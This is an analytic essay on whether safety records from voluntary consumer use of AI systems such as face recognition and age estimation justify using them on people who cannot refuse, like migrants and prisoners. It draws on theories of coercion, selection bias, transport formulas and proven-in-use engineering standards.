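# Whether safety evidence from voluntary consumer use transfers to coercive deployments

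## The argument from consumer experience, and what makes a deployment coercive

Companies sell AI systems that recognise faces, estimate ages, track locations and flag unusual behaviour. Much of the evidence that these systems are safe comes from people who chose to use them, such as customers who can switch a feature off and volunteers who signed up for a trial. Governments and employers use similar systems on prisoners, migrants and workers, most of whom cannot switch them off. Judging whether a good record among willing users shows that a system is safe for unwilling ones requires the same kind of inference as judging whether a drug that helped healthy adults will help sick children.

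Face recognition is used in both consumer and coercive settings. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, an iPhone's camera projects thousands of invisible dots onto the owner's face to make a depth map, then compares it with the face the owner enrolled. Enrolment is optional, and the owner can disable the feature at any time. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock the phone at less than 1 in 1,000,000, though it is higher for twins, siblings and children under 13. After five failed matches, the phone asks for a passcode. If a failed match was close and the owner then enters the passcode, the phone corrects for the failure by updating its stored face data.

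US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents also use face recognition on a phone. Their app, Mobile Fortify, lets them scan people they encounter and search several government databases for a match. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use during an enforcement campaign in Minnesota. Under an internal Department of Homeland Security document, reported in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, a person whom an agent has stopped may not decline a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The person scanned has not enrolled and has no passcode to use instead, and a wrong result can affect whether the agent lets them go.

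The *subject* of a system is the person it measures, monitors or judges. The *operator* is whoever runs the system and acts on its output, such as an agency or employer. When a phone uses face recognition, its owner is both, because the owner looks into the camera and decides what to do if the phone stays locked. *Safety evidence* means test results, usage records, incident reports and feedback offered to show that a system does little harm. This evidence *transfers* when a finding from one population and setting also holds in another. *Voluntary use* is use by people who can decline the system at the start and stop using it later with little consequence. A *coercive deployment* is use on people who cannot refuse or leave without a serious penalty, such as detention, removal from the country or loss of livelihood.

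### The argument in five premises

Spelled out in full, the case for carrying the consumer record over to a coercive deployment runs like this:

1. Consenting users suffered few recorded harms, and the record is complete.
2. The deployed system is the same.
3. The new subjects and conditions are like the old ones in whatever affects errors.
4. An error costs the new subjects about as much as it cost the old ones.
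5. People will notice and correct errors as well as they did before.

Therefore the deployment will be about as safe as the consumer use was.

There is nothing wrong with the form of this. If all five premises hold, the conclusion is reasonable, and people accept arguments of this shape about bridges and vaccines all the time. The trouble is how much the premises have to carry. A rough formula shows where each one enters. Take the expected harm to one person as

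*n* × *e* × (1 − *r*) × *c*

where *n* is the number of times the system processes that person, *e* the chance of an error each time, *r* the share of errors that someone puts right before they do damage, and *c* the cost of an error that nobody puts right. Premises 2 and 3 hold *e* steady between the two settings. Premise 4 does the same for *c*, and premise 5 for *r*. Premise 1 supplies the reassuring total from the consumer side, which users accumulated over whatever *n* they themselves chose.

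Suppose, with invented figures, that face matching fails once in 200 attempts in every deployment. A phone owner who unlocks the phone forty times a day has a failure about every five days and types a passcode instead. A migrant who must check in by face once a day has fewer than two failures a year. But if one of those failures reaches an officer as a missed check-in and nobody corrects it, the migrant may lose more in a day than the phone owner loses in a lifetime of retyping passcodes. Even a careful accuracy test would miss this difference in harm, because it measures only the error rate, *e*, which is the same in both cases.

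### Who reasons this way

Hardly anyone states the whole argument. It turns up in pieces, usually as a remark that the technology is already familiar.

The UK Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) is a good example. It is a public guide to software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, which the department plans to introduce at the border in 2027 for cases where officers doubt that an asylum seeker is a child. Under the heading "A technology that's becoming part of everyday life", the guide says that readers may have encountered the software when buying alcohol online or joining a social media platform, and that supermarkets have tried it at self-checkouts. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, names Instagram, Sony PlayStation and OnlyFans among the platforms that use it. Angela Eagle, then the responsible minister, had linked consumer use to the technology's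 progress more directly in July 2025. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced in EIN's *Home Office to trial AI estimation tool for assessing age*, Eagle said the technology was continuing to improve "as it becomes more widely adopted by online retailers", social media sites and other companies.

The Home Office also relies on evidence from outside shops. The guide cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on about 11 million images from visas, arrest mugshots, border crossings and immigration offices. The department is running its own trials through 2026, and an officer will still make each decision. These tests and trials are far better evidence for premise 3 than any number of supermarket trials. The everyday comparison makes the technology seem harmless, but that impression depends on premises 4 and 5, which an accuracy test does not address.

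According to the guide, shops commonly set the *challenge age* at 25, so the system treats any customer it estimates to be younger than 25 as possibly under 18. A 22-year-old who is flagged this way can show some other proof of age and buy the wine. But WIRED's *The UK will scan asylum-seekers’ faces for age checks* reports that many asylum seekers have no such proof, and a child whom officials wrongly class as an adult can lose legal protections and end up in an adult detention centre.

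Critics of electronic monitoring describe a looser version of the argument. In *Carceral Surveillance and the Dangers of “Better-than-Incarceration” Reasoning*, Kilgore, Sanders and Weisburd describe a habit of thought in which video doorbells and targeted advertising have made surveillance so ordinary that an ankle monitor seems no worse than a Fitbit. This is how opponents of the practice word it, so it doesn't prove that any particular judge or vendor thinks this way. Sometimes, though, the same product does move between settings. *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance* (McErlean, Sum and colleagues, 2025) found that Veriato, a program for monitoring employees' productivity, is also used on people on parole. In that case premise 2 may well be true, but the other four premises still need support.

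### What philosophers mean by coercion

Most modern discussion of coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account, in which one party, P, coerces another, Q, out of doing an action, A, when (1) P aims to keep Q from doing A; (2) P communicates a claim to Q; (3) the claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about something that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it; (4) Q finds the claim credible; (5) Q does not do A; and (6) Q refrains partly to make that consequence less likely.

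A woman wears an ankle monitor that fits well. An officer tells her that she will go to a detention centre if she cuts it off. She believes the officer, and keeps the monitor on at least partly for that reason.

Nozick's conditions for coercion fit a street scan badly. An agent who simply raises a phone to someone's face has made no proposal, and the person has made no choice, so by those conditions nobody has coerced anybody. That is an odd result, because the person being scanned has the least say of all. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deals with it by separating physical coercion, which works by force on the body, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. Scott Anderson, building on J. R. Lucas, treats both as ways in which a powerful party enforces its decisions. The encyclopedia gives the example of a bouncer who can carry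 a patron out whether she likes it or not. If she walks out when he threatens to do so, her leaving is no more voluntary than being carried. Someone who turns to face the camera because the agent will scan them anyway is in the same position. A notion of coercion that covers both kinds is more useful for judging safety evidence, since the photograph enters the database either way.

Threats are also hard to distinguish from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off and an offer is a proposal to make them better off, but both depend on a point of comparison, which Nozick called the *baseline*. He identified two possible baselines, what normally happens and what morally ought to happen. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared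 with what morally ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is still the usual starting point, kept to the moral baseline and set a two-part test for coercion. The proposer must indicate that refusal will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, typically because he will violate one of her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Suppose an officer proposes an ankle monitor in place of detention. If the state may rightly detain the woman, the monitor improves on her baseline and the proposal is an offer. If she ought to be at liberty while a court hears her case, the proposal is a threat.

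David Zimmerman would reach the second verdict for a different reason. He held that an offer can be coercive when the person making it also prevents a better alternative, like an employer who offers islanders very low wages and stops them from building boats. An agency that controls both the monitoring and the detention looks rather like that employer, though someone who thinks the detention is rightful will dispute the comparison.

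These distinctions matter a great deal in ethics and law, but Wertheimer's test is awkward for sorting safety evidence. Two deployments could use the same software with the same penalties, yet only one would count as coercive because of a point of immigration law that has no effect on the error rate. Kiener describes a rival family of views that define coercion without a moral judgment. On these views, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces legitimately. The definition of a coercive deployment given earlier belongs to this family, since a lawful detention removes the subject's way out as completely as an unlawful one. Calling a deployment coercive therefore leaves open whether it is justified, and some coercive deployments surely are.

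### Rational choices that are not voluntary

María, a 21-year-old mother in the San Francisco area with no criminal record, has worn an ankle monitor for almost two years. In *ICE steps up surveillance of immigrants with increased electronic monitoring*, Daly (2026) describes her and other immigrants who find the devices confining and glitchy, and who struggle to get or keep work while wearing them. BI Incorporated runs the monitoring programme, and its parent company, GEO Group, runs detention centres.

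Nearly anyone would choose the monitor over a cell. Kilgore and colleagues, who want much less monitoring, grant that a day on the device may be better than a day in jail. They also show that American judges have upheld restrictions on people on probation because the defendant "could have rejected probation and elected prison". On that reasoning, a person who picks the lesser burden has consented to it.

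The philosopher Serena Olsaretti's account of voluntariness explains what goes wrong. On her definition, a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. For example, Daisy is free to leave her desert city, but she stays because she would die in the desert, so her choice is not voluntary. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she cannot cross, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she has no wish to go.

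Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, tightens the definition by counting an alternative as unacceptable only if it involves serious harm to the person, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own, above a level that anyone could reasonably expect her to bear. The alternative must be unacceptable on its own merits, not merely much worse than another option. Choosing the monitor is rational because it is better than the cell, but whether the choice is voluntary depends on what the cell itself is like. If detention means losing a job, a home and daily contact with a child, the harm is well above any sensible threshold, and a woman who accepts the monitor for that reason chooses rationally but non-voluntarily.

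Wendy's case is a warning in the opposite direction. A prisoner may like a face scan that opens a door faster than a guard would. His contentment is real, but it doesn't show that he could leave, so a satisfaction survey would never detect his confinement.

D'Hotman, Pugh and Douglas (2018) make a serious case on the other side in *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* They consider courts that offer heroin-dependent offenders a substitute drug, methadone, in return for a shorter prison term, and they doubt that such an offer invalidates the offender's consent. If they are right, and María's consent would be valid too, putting the monitor on her would be easier to defend. But it would still be hard for her to take it off when it malfunctions, and the safety evidence depends on wearers being able to do that. Kiener notes that some theorists deny that coercion is a single concept across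 contexts, so a person may give valid consent and still be unable to leave.

Some critics had worried that results from voluntary methadone programmes would not carry over to coerced patients, because treatment needs a motivated patient. D'Hotman and colleagues also cite multiple studies in which patients who entered under coercion did as well as volunteers, and others suggesting they may do better because they stay longer. So coercion does not always prevent results from transferring, and it would be wrong to claim that consumer evidence is worthless for coerced subjects. But researchers learned this by measuring coerced patients, and could not have learned it from the volunteers' results alone. Longer stays are also much weaker evidence that the treatment suits patients when the alternative is prison than when patients are free to leave.

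Kilgore and colleagues also object that the comparison with jail assumes everyone on a monitor would otherwise be locked up, which they call an unproven empirical claim. Monitoring leaves a person worse off if a judge would otherwise have released them outright, and nobody can say with confidence how many such people there are.

### Four powers that consumers have

"Coercive" is still a coarse label, because a phone owner can do several things that a detainee cannot, and in practice some people can do only some of them.

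The *power to refuse* determines who enters the data. People who expect a camera to misread them can avoid a consumer product, so the errors it would make on them never enter its record. When an operator makes use compulsory, these people are included, which puts premise 3 in doubt even if the software is unchanged. Research ethics creates the same gap in formal trials. The Belmont Report, an influential set of American guidelines, requires voluntary participation. *Medication assisted treatment (MAT) in criminal justice settings as a double-edged sword* reproduces a summary in which the US Office for Human Research Protections warns against overt threats and against pressure from people in authority who can impose sanctions. A properly run trial therefore recruits people who are able to say no. This is right, but it means that the trial's participants differ from a prison population in their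 ability to refuse.

Being able to leave is different from being able to refuse, since someone may freely agree to a monitor and be unable to get rid of it a month later. The *power to leave* limits *n*, the number of exposures, because a user whom an app keeps failing deletes it, and the harm stops. Even a complete record of what happened to consumers therefore omits any further harm they would have suffered had they been unable to stop. This is a problem for premise 1, because a low count of harms may show either that the system does little harm or that people left before it did more.

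A *fallback* is another way to get the same result when the system fails, such as a passcode or an identity card. It keeps the harm from an error small, so premise 4 may not hold without one. Fallbacks are easy to leave out of a safety assessment because they are not part of the software. Apple requires every Face ID user to set up a passcode, but an agency could license an equally accurate face matcher and provide no fallback.

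Last, there is the *power to contest safely*, meaning that a subject can dispute a result without risking something worse. Premise 5 depends on this power. A customer who complains to a phone maker risks little more than wasted time. Kiener reports an argument that prisoners, confined and under the control of guards, may come to feel that they cannot refuse anything asked of them. People in that position are unlikely to report errors, even if no one threatens them. They fit Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which a person is dominated when someone else can interfere with their choices at any time, even if that person rarely does, and so makes choices with the aim of staying in favour. An operator therefore learns very little about the error rate from a lack of complaints by dominated subjects.

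None of the four corresponds to Premise 2. A system can differ between settings for reasons unrelated to anyone's freedom. The operator may set a different threshold, or the task may differ, as with the two face scans, where one compares a face with a single stored record and the other searches whole databases.

The table applies the four powers to six uses. The entries describe typical arrangements, and several are matters of judgement.

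| Use | Refuse | Leave | Fallback | Contest safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlocking | Yes, enrolment is optional | Yes, at any time | Passcode | Yes |
| Airport face scan with an opt-out | Yes, for travellers who know they may | Yes, at the next checkpoint | Identity document, which an officer checks | Mostly, though the officer controls passage |
| Workplace clock-in | At the risk of the job | By quitting | Only if the employer keeps one, such as a badge | Partly; the employer judges the complaint |
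| Immigration check-in app | Not without risking detention or closer monitoring | When the agency agrees | At an officer's discretion | Doubtful; the agency can detain the person complaining |
| Monitored prison calls | Only by not calling | On release | Letters and visits, which staff may also monitor | Doubtful; staff control daily life |
| Street scan | No | The stop ends, but the photograph stays on file | Only if the agent accepts a document | Hardly, during the stop |

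The airport row shows that whether people submit voluntarily can depend on what they know. In *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, Miller (2026) tells American travellers that the scan may seem inevitable but that they can opt out, almost certainly without major repercussions. A traveller who doesn't know this may submit because she thinks she would miss her flight if she refused. Colburn gives a similar example, in which a bank manager opens the safe for a robber without knowing that his gun is empty. She had an acceptable alternative but acted non-voluntarily because she didn't know she had one. An opt-out protects few people if few know about it, and the record of such a checkpoint includes both willing subjects and resigned ones.

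Work is the hardest case to classify. McErlean and colleagues distinguish workers from prisoners because workers can escape surveillance by quitting. But John Stuart Mill, writing about the social punishment of unpopular opinions, remarked that people "might as well be imprisoned" as shut out from earning their bread. How closely a worker's position resembles a prisoner's depends on the labour market. Joan McGregor's conditions for coercive bargaining power depend on whether the weaker party relies on the stronger for want of other options, and whether the stronger can influence some serious evil befalling the weaker. A warehouse worker meets these conditions only weakly in a city with thirty warehouses, but much more fully in a town with one, with rent due. Data-protection regulators have questioned whether workers freely agree to biometric clock-in for much the same reason.

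Coercion comes in degrees, along more than one dimension. A street scan removes any power to refuse, though it may be over in a minute. People monitored through SmartLINK, the phone app many in ICE's monitoring programme use to check in, may stay at home with their families, but the monitoring can last for years. A critic of street scans should focus most on who is being scanned and what happens to them after a wrong match. With SmartLINK, the repeated exposure and the risk of complaining matter more. Classifying a deployment only as coercive or not doesn't show which premise needs evidence.

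Operators can also change these entries without changing the software. *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that ICE has been shifting people from a low-cost phone app to GPS ankle monitors. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) describes a plan to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. A matcher that performed acceptably with one agency's fallbacks and complaints process would then run under a thousand different arrangements, and its accuracy figures would look the same in all of them.

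## Whom the consumer record describes

A consumer record leaves out the people who avoided the product. This is *selection bias*, an error that arises when the people in the data differ from the people a conclusion is about. A technology company can rarely measure this bias because it knows little about people who never signed up. Medical researchers sometimes can, because some of their largest studies recruit volunteers in countries that already keep good health statistics, so they can compare the volunteers with everyone else.

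### Half a million volunteers

UK Biobank is a British health study of about half a million people. Between 2006 and 2010 its organisers mailed invitations to 9.2 million adults aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its assessment centres, and 5.5% of them took part. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) compares these volunteers with the people who did not take part and with national surveys. In the least deprived areas 8.3% of those invited took part, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived areas. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of the volunteers smoked, compared with 22% nationally. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among volunteers was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women.

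The survey volunteers' risk of dying was half as high because they were healthier to begin with, not because they took part. With a product, it is easier to overlook how its users differed beforehand, because a good product is a sensible explanation for a low count of harms and people feel little need to look for another.

Selection can also make outcomes look worse than they are in the wider population. Prostate cancer was more common among the volunteers than in the population, and Fry and colleagues suspect that health-conscious men have more tests for it. The count of a harm therefore depends partly on how hard people look for it. *Persistent Sleep Disturbance Following Pandemic Lockdowns*, which used a study of people who tracked their COVID symptoms through an app, found that people with longer illnesses were more likely to take part than those who recovered quickly. Customers with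 a grievance may likewise be more willing to fill in a survey, which would make a product look worse than it is. Critics who assume that consumer data must understate the danger are also guessing, unless they can explain who stayed away and why.

### What volunteers can still show

Fry and colleagues concede that UK Biobank is unsuitable for estimating how common a disease is. They argue that it can still show what raises or lowers the risk of disease, because this requires large numbers of people at each level of exposure rather than a nationally representative sample.

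Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) tested that claim in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* by comparing UK Biobank with 18 English and Scottish studies in which, on average, 68% of people had agreed to take part. Death rates differed, as expected, but the links between risk factors and death were very similar. In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of those who never had, compared with 1.99 times in the other studies.

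A later comparison had much less favourable results. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) checked 21 associations between characteristics such as age, health, education and employment against the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate. All 21 differed from those in the census, and a few had the wrong sign. For example, volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, probably because frail older people tend not to travel to an assessment centre.

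The two results conflict less than they seem to. Health, education and employment all influence who volunteers, so one would expect associations among them to be the most distorted. When van Alten and colleagues corrected the links between lifestyle and death, most changed little. Physical inactivity was the exception. Inactive people died at 1.34 times the rate of very active people before the correction and 2.03 times after it. An association seems most prone to distortion when both variables affect who takes part.

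"This system did little harm" is a claim about a rate, and neither side argues that rates among volunteers apply to other people. Consumer data are more reliable for comparisons. If dim light triples a camera's error rate among phone owners, it may well have a similar effect among detainees. But to estimate the detainees' error rate in dim light, someone must first measure it in good light. *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* gives a medical example of the problem with relying on volunteers' rates. Models that predict lung cancer appeared to overestimate the risk when researchers checked them on UK Biobank, possibly because the volunteers had unusually little lung cancer, so the models may have been accurate for everyone else.

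### Averaging with the new population's weights

A biased record can sometimes be corrected by someone who knows how the two populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. They imagine researchers who run a trial in Los Angeles and want to use the results in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only difference that matters, the researchers can use what is known as a *transport formula*:

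P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P∗(z)

Here *x* is the exposure, *y* is the outcome, and *z* is the group a person belongs to, such as an age band. *P* is the study population and *P∗* is the new one. *do*(*x*) means that somebody imposes the exposure on everyone instead of letting people choose it. The formula multiplies the rate of harm in each group of the study population by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the results.

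Suppose a system harms 0.1% of people who have a fallback, such as an identity card, and 5% of people who have none.

| Population | With a fallback | Without one | Overall rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 98% | 2% | 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2% |
| Coerced subjects | 20% | 80% | 0.20 × 0.1% + 0.80 × 5% ≈ 4% |

Harm is about twenty times as common in the second row, although the software and the rate of harm within each group are the same in both. The consumer average looks low because people without a fallback are too few to raise it much. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example, in which a system tested on 100 examples gets all 90 from one group right and all 10 from another wrong, making it 90% accurate overall but useless to the second group.

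The formula helps the case for transfer in one respect, because it allows the two populations to differ, as any two populations do. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a list of possible problems sounds prudent while a stated assumption attracts criticism. Opponents of a deployment can also list differences between prisoners and shoppers without asking whether any of them affects the harm rate within a group. A vendor who publishes the group rates and the expected mix of subjects at least gives critics specific claims to dispute.

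The most disputable assumption is that the rate within each group stays the same. A compulsory deployment is close to what do(*x*) in the formula represents, since an agency imposes the system on everyone, whereas a consumer record comes from people who chose the system and kept using it. Someone without an identity card will probably abandon an age-checking camera that often gets their age wrong, and may keep using one that nearly always gets it right. The people without a card who remain in the record are then those the camera reads well, so their 5% is too low for people without a card in general. If the true figure were 20%, the coerced population's rate would be about 16% instead of 4%.

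### When the correction fails

Sometimes nobody recorded the trait that matters, only a proxy for it. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, neither New York nor Los Angeles has data on age, but both have data on language proficiency, which varies with age but does not itself change how people respond to the treatment. A New Yorker may be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same language score, and would then respond differently, so weighting by language score could make the estimate worse.

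Passport ownership could mislead in the same way. A shopper who owns a passport can usually fetch it to settle a dispute about their age, but the authorities may be holding a detainee's passport, or an officer may refuse to accept it. An analyst who sorted both populations by passport ownership would give that detainee the shopper's low rate of harm. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the error. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that identical data can fit two causal stories that call for different formulas, so the analyst has to know how a passport works as a fallback in each place.

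Reweighting can work well under good conditions, as it did in UK Biobank. Van Alten and colleagues gave more weight to volunteers who resembled the people who had stayed away, using characteristics recorded in both the study and the census, such as education, housing and self-reported health. On average, this removed 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no characteristics. It removed about 69% when they left the two characteristics in each association out of the weights, to mimic a study that lacked them. These results are impressive for a correction based on a few facts about each person, but they depended on a census that had reached nearly everyone. Van Alten and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits such as personality may also affect who volunteers.

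Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, observes that many studies of data from smartphones, wearables and search engines cannot identify the populations that produced the data, and that companies restrict access to their data. An outside researcher who wanted to reweight such data would often not know how many users lacked a fallback or what happened to them.

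Reweighting also fails when the data include nobody like the new subjects. If every consumer had a fallback, the record contains no harm rate for people without one. In the invented example, the coerced population's rate could then be anywhere from 0.02% to just over 80%, and no weighting scheme can narrow that range. A little overlap helps less than it seems to. Among 10,000 consumers in the original mix, 200 have no fallback and about ten of those come to harm, so the 4% estimate for the coerced population rests almost entirely on those ten people. Van Alten and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in UK Biobank, where they calculated that volunteering had cut the effective sample size to about 32% of the original.

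The millions of users that companies like to cite do not correct for selection bias. In early 2021, a survey of US Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week and, as Chiolero recounts, overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A carefully designed online panel of about 1,000 people came close to the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median sample of 25,000 erred by 37 points on average and one with a median of 2,700 erred by 14. A larger sample shrinks the margin of error but does not remove the bias, so the larger surveys looked more trustworthy even though they were less accurate.

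### The users who left

The consumer record leaves out people who never joined and overrepresents some groups among those who did. A survey of current users also misses people who joined, were harmed and left.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 people start using a product and 1,000 of them are harmed. Of those 1,000, 800 quit, and nobody else does. That leaves 9,200 users, 200 of whom have been harmed. If all of them answered a survey truthfully, it would find a harm rate of 2.2%, although 10% of the people who started using the product were harmed. Because the error comes from leaving out the people who quit, better questions or a repeat survey of current users next year wouldn't correct it.

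A company that knows how many people left, but not why, can still put limits on the rate of harm. If none of the 800 leavers came to harm, the rate among the original 10,000 was 2%. If all of them did, it was 10%. People also leave for unrelated reasons, such as boredom or a new phone, which widens the limits. If another 2,000 users left unharmed, a survey of those who remain would give a rate of 2.8%, but as far as the company could tell, the true rate could be anything from 2% to 30%. Telephoning a random sample of leavers would narrow that range quickly, so it is fair to ask this of a vendor who offers customer satisfaction as safety evidence.

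*Missing data as data* makes a related point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglaries must be rare there, but the same result means much less if only 10% answer. An absence of reports is informative to the extent that the people who could have reported something were still around to be asked.

People who stop using a product also stop contributing feedback. An iPhone owner who gets tired of failed matches and turns Face ID off, for instance, no longer types the passcodes that prompt the phone to correct its stored face data. If a company refines a product using feedback from its remaining users, each version will tend to suit those users better. Complaints then fall partly because the product has improved and partly because dissatisfied users have left.

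### No harm so far

Some consumer records contain no serious harm. Surgeons faced this kind of evidence in the 1990s, when some who had taken up keyhole surgery claimed that none of their patients had died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened to any of *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

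If each person has a probability *p* of coming to harm, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* people escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives the largest risk that would still leave a one in twenty chance of seeing no harm. For small *p*, that risk is almost exactly 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if 3,000 people each use a system once and none is harmed, the risk is probably no more than about 0.1%. But if only 15 of them resembled the people on whom an agency wants to use the system, the bound for that group has to come from those 15. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule only for samples above 30, but the full expression, (1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, gives an upper bound of about 18%. The same record is therefore compatible with a risk of one in a thousand for the average customer and nearly one in five for the agency's subjects.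 Applying the rule to subgroups is ordinary practice in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an account of how drug-safety specialists weigh evidence, does so by age and gender.

The calculation depends on the 3,000 being different people. Thirty customers who each use a system a hundred times also produce 3,000 uses, but a system that works well on someone's face today will probably work on it tomorrow, so their record provides little more evidence than one use by each customer would.

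It also assumes that somebody would have noticed a harm. When a study reports zero adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they followed for how long. In their guidance, drug regulators also tell companies not to use the number of unprompted complaints to estimate how common a side effect is. App-store reviews and support tickets are unprompted too, so they are useful for discovering that a problem exists but poor evidence that it is rare.

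A Bayesian statistician would object that an upper limit of 18% is far too pessimistic because it ignores prior knowledge, but that knowledge has to be about the right people. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine the data with what they already know, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is sound advice in general, and nobody who had seen a face matcher work on thousands of people would seriously expect it to harm a fifth of new subjects. An analyst who starts with no view about the risk and then sees 15 people escape harm gets an upper limit of about 17%. Counting the other 2,985 customers as if they too were new subjects lowers the limit to about 0.1%. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that the customers and the new subjects are alike, which the record was supposed to help establish. Results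 from a similar system on similar subjects would be a much better source for the prior.

### Proven in use

Safety engineers have argued for decades over when a system's good record in one setting justifies using it in another, and they have written rules about it. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems whose failure could injure people, such as the sensors and controllers that shut down an overheating plant. Manufacturers normally have to follow the standard's methods when designing a component, but a component designed without them may still qualify if it is *proven in use*, meaning that its operating history is long, well documented and relevant.

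The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), an industry guide, calls the requirements for a proven-in-use claim "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs a formal system for collecting reliability data that distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones, and records of hours in use and firmware revisions. The user also needs evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* (2025) reproduces an explanation by the standard's publisher that the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or "sufficiently close" to them. If they differ in any way, the supplier has to show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are unlikely enough. Even with a good history, the supplier must still meet the standard's requirements on what the system does once it detects a fault. For a face matcher,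 this would mean that an agency had to show separately what happens to a person after a failed match.

Peter Ladkin thinks even these rules are too loose. His *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013) gives an invented example of a temperature sensor. A hundred units have run the same software version for over half a million hours in total without a dangerous failure. The plants are normally at about 100°C. Occasionally the temperature spikes to 500°C, and the operators then shut the plant down and inspect it. A new customer's plant reaches such extremes for a few hours every day. This is within the sensor's specification, so an assessor decides that the conditions are similar enough. But the supplier has had to switch to new supporting chips, which raise more error signals in the heat. In the new plant, the software repeatedly has to handle four of these signals at once, until it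 runs out of memory and crashes. This happens about once every two weeks, while the safety requirement permits one dangerous failure in roughly ten years.

The fault had not shown up before because every shutdown at the old plants restarted the software and cleared its memory, so their good record depended on being able to shut down. Giving more weight to the hours of extreme heat in the old data would still have predicted no failures, because none had occurred in those hours. The fault depended on how many extreme spells came in a row without a restart, and the old plants never had more than one. A consumer who stops using a product after a bad day breaks the sequence in much the same way.

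Ladkin draws three conditions from the story. The distribution of inputs in the new setting must be identical to that in the old one, the supplier must be certain of detecting every failure, and there must be enough failure-free hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free hours give 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur no more than once in 100,000 hours, though Ladkin more cautiously gives 90%. Requiring identical inputs is stricter than the transport formula, which allows a different mix of groups if the rate within each group is known and stable. The looser condition seems reasonable for a simple component if engineers understand what causes it to fail. Otherwise, it is hard to see what besides near-identical use would justify relying on history alone.

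*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) accepts that a machine-learning component could qualify as proven in use, and notes that the standards set numerical criteria such as the length of use, the number of operations and the failure rate. A popular consumer product might easily meet these criteria, but for most AI systems it is harder to show that the conditions of past use are comparable to those of a new deployment. An engineer can write down the temperature and humidity in which a sensor has worked, but no such short list covers the relevant conditions for a camera that reads faces. Barocas and colleagues point out that test images may misrepresent the lighting and poses a system will meet in practice, and that tests on images alone leave out the person who acts on the result.

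Operating history matters more for AI because there are fewer other ways to show that a system is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, notes that machine learning rules out most established methods of assuring safety, so developers rely on evidence from the road. It warns that naive attempts at a conservative estimate can be too optimistic, and that a fall in the number of times human drivers take over is not a suitable basis for safety claims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that researchers who run trials of how access to AI affects people should state the population, task, organisation and system version to which a result applies, and what further evidence would support applying it more widely.

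The study of self-driving cars also covers what an assessor may conclude when a car moves to a "less stressful" environment. The old record can then count in the car's favour, since the car has already handled harder conditions. Most coercive deployments move in the opposite direction, from people who can fall back on a passcode or an identity card to people who have neither. A good record among people who could not refuse and had no fallback would be strong evidence for using the same system in a shop, provided somebody had counted the failures properly.

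## Face recognition with cooperative and uncooperative subjects

Premise 3 holds that the new subjects and conditions are like the old ones in everything that affects errors. For face recognition, that includes the lighting, the camera, the angle of the head and whether the person cooperates. Testers have measured some of these effects, so the premise can be checked against data.

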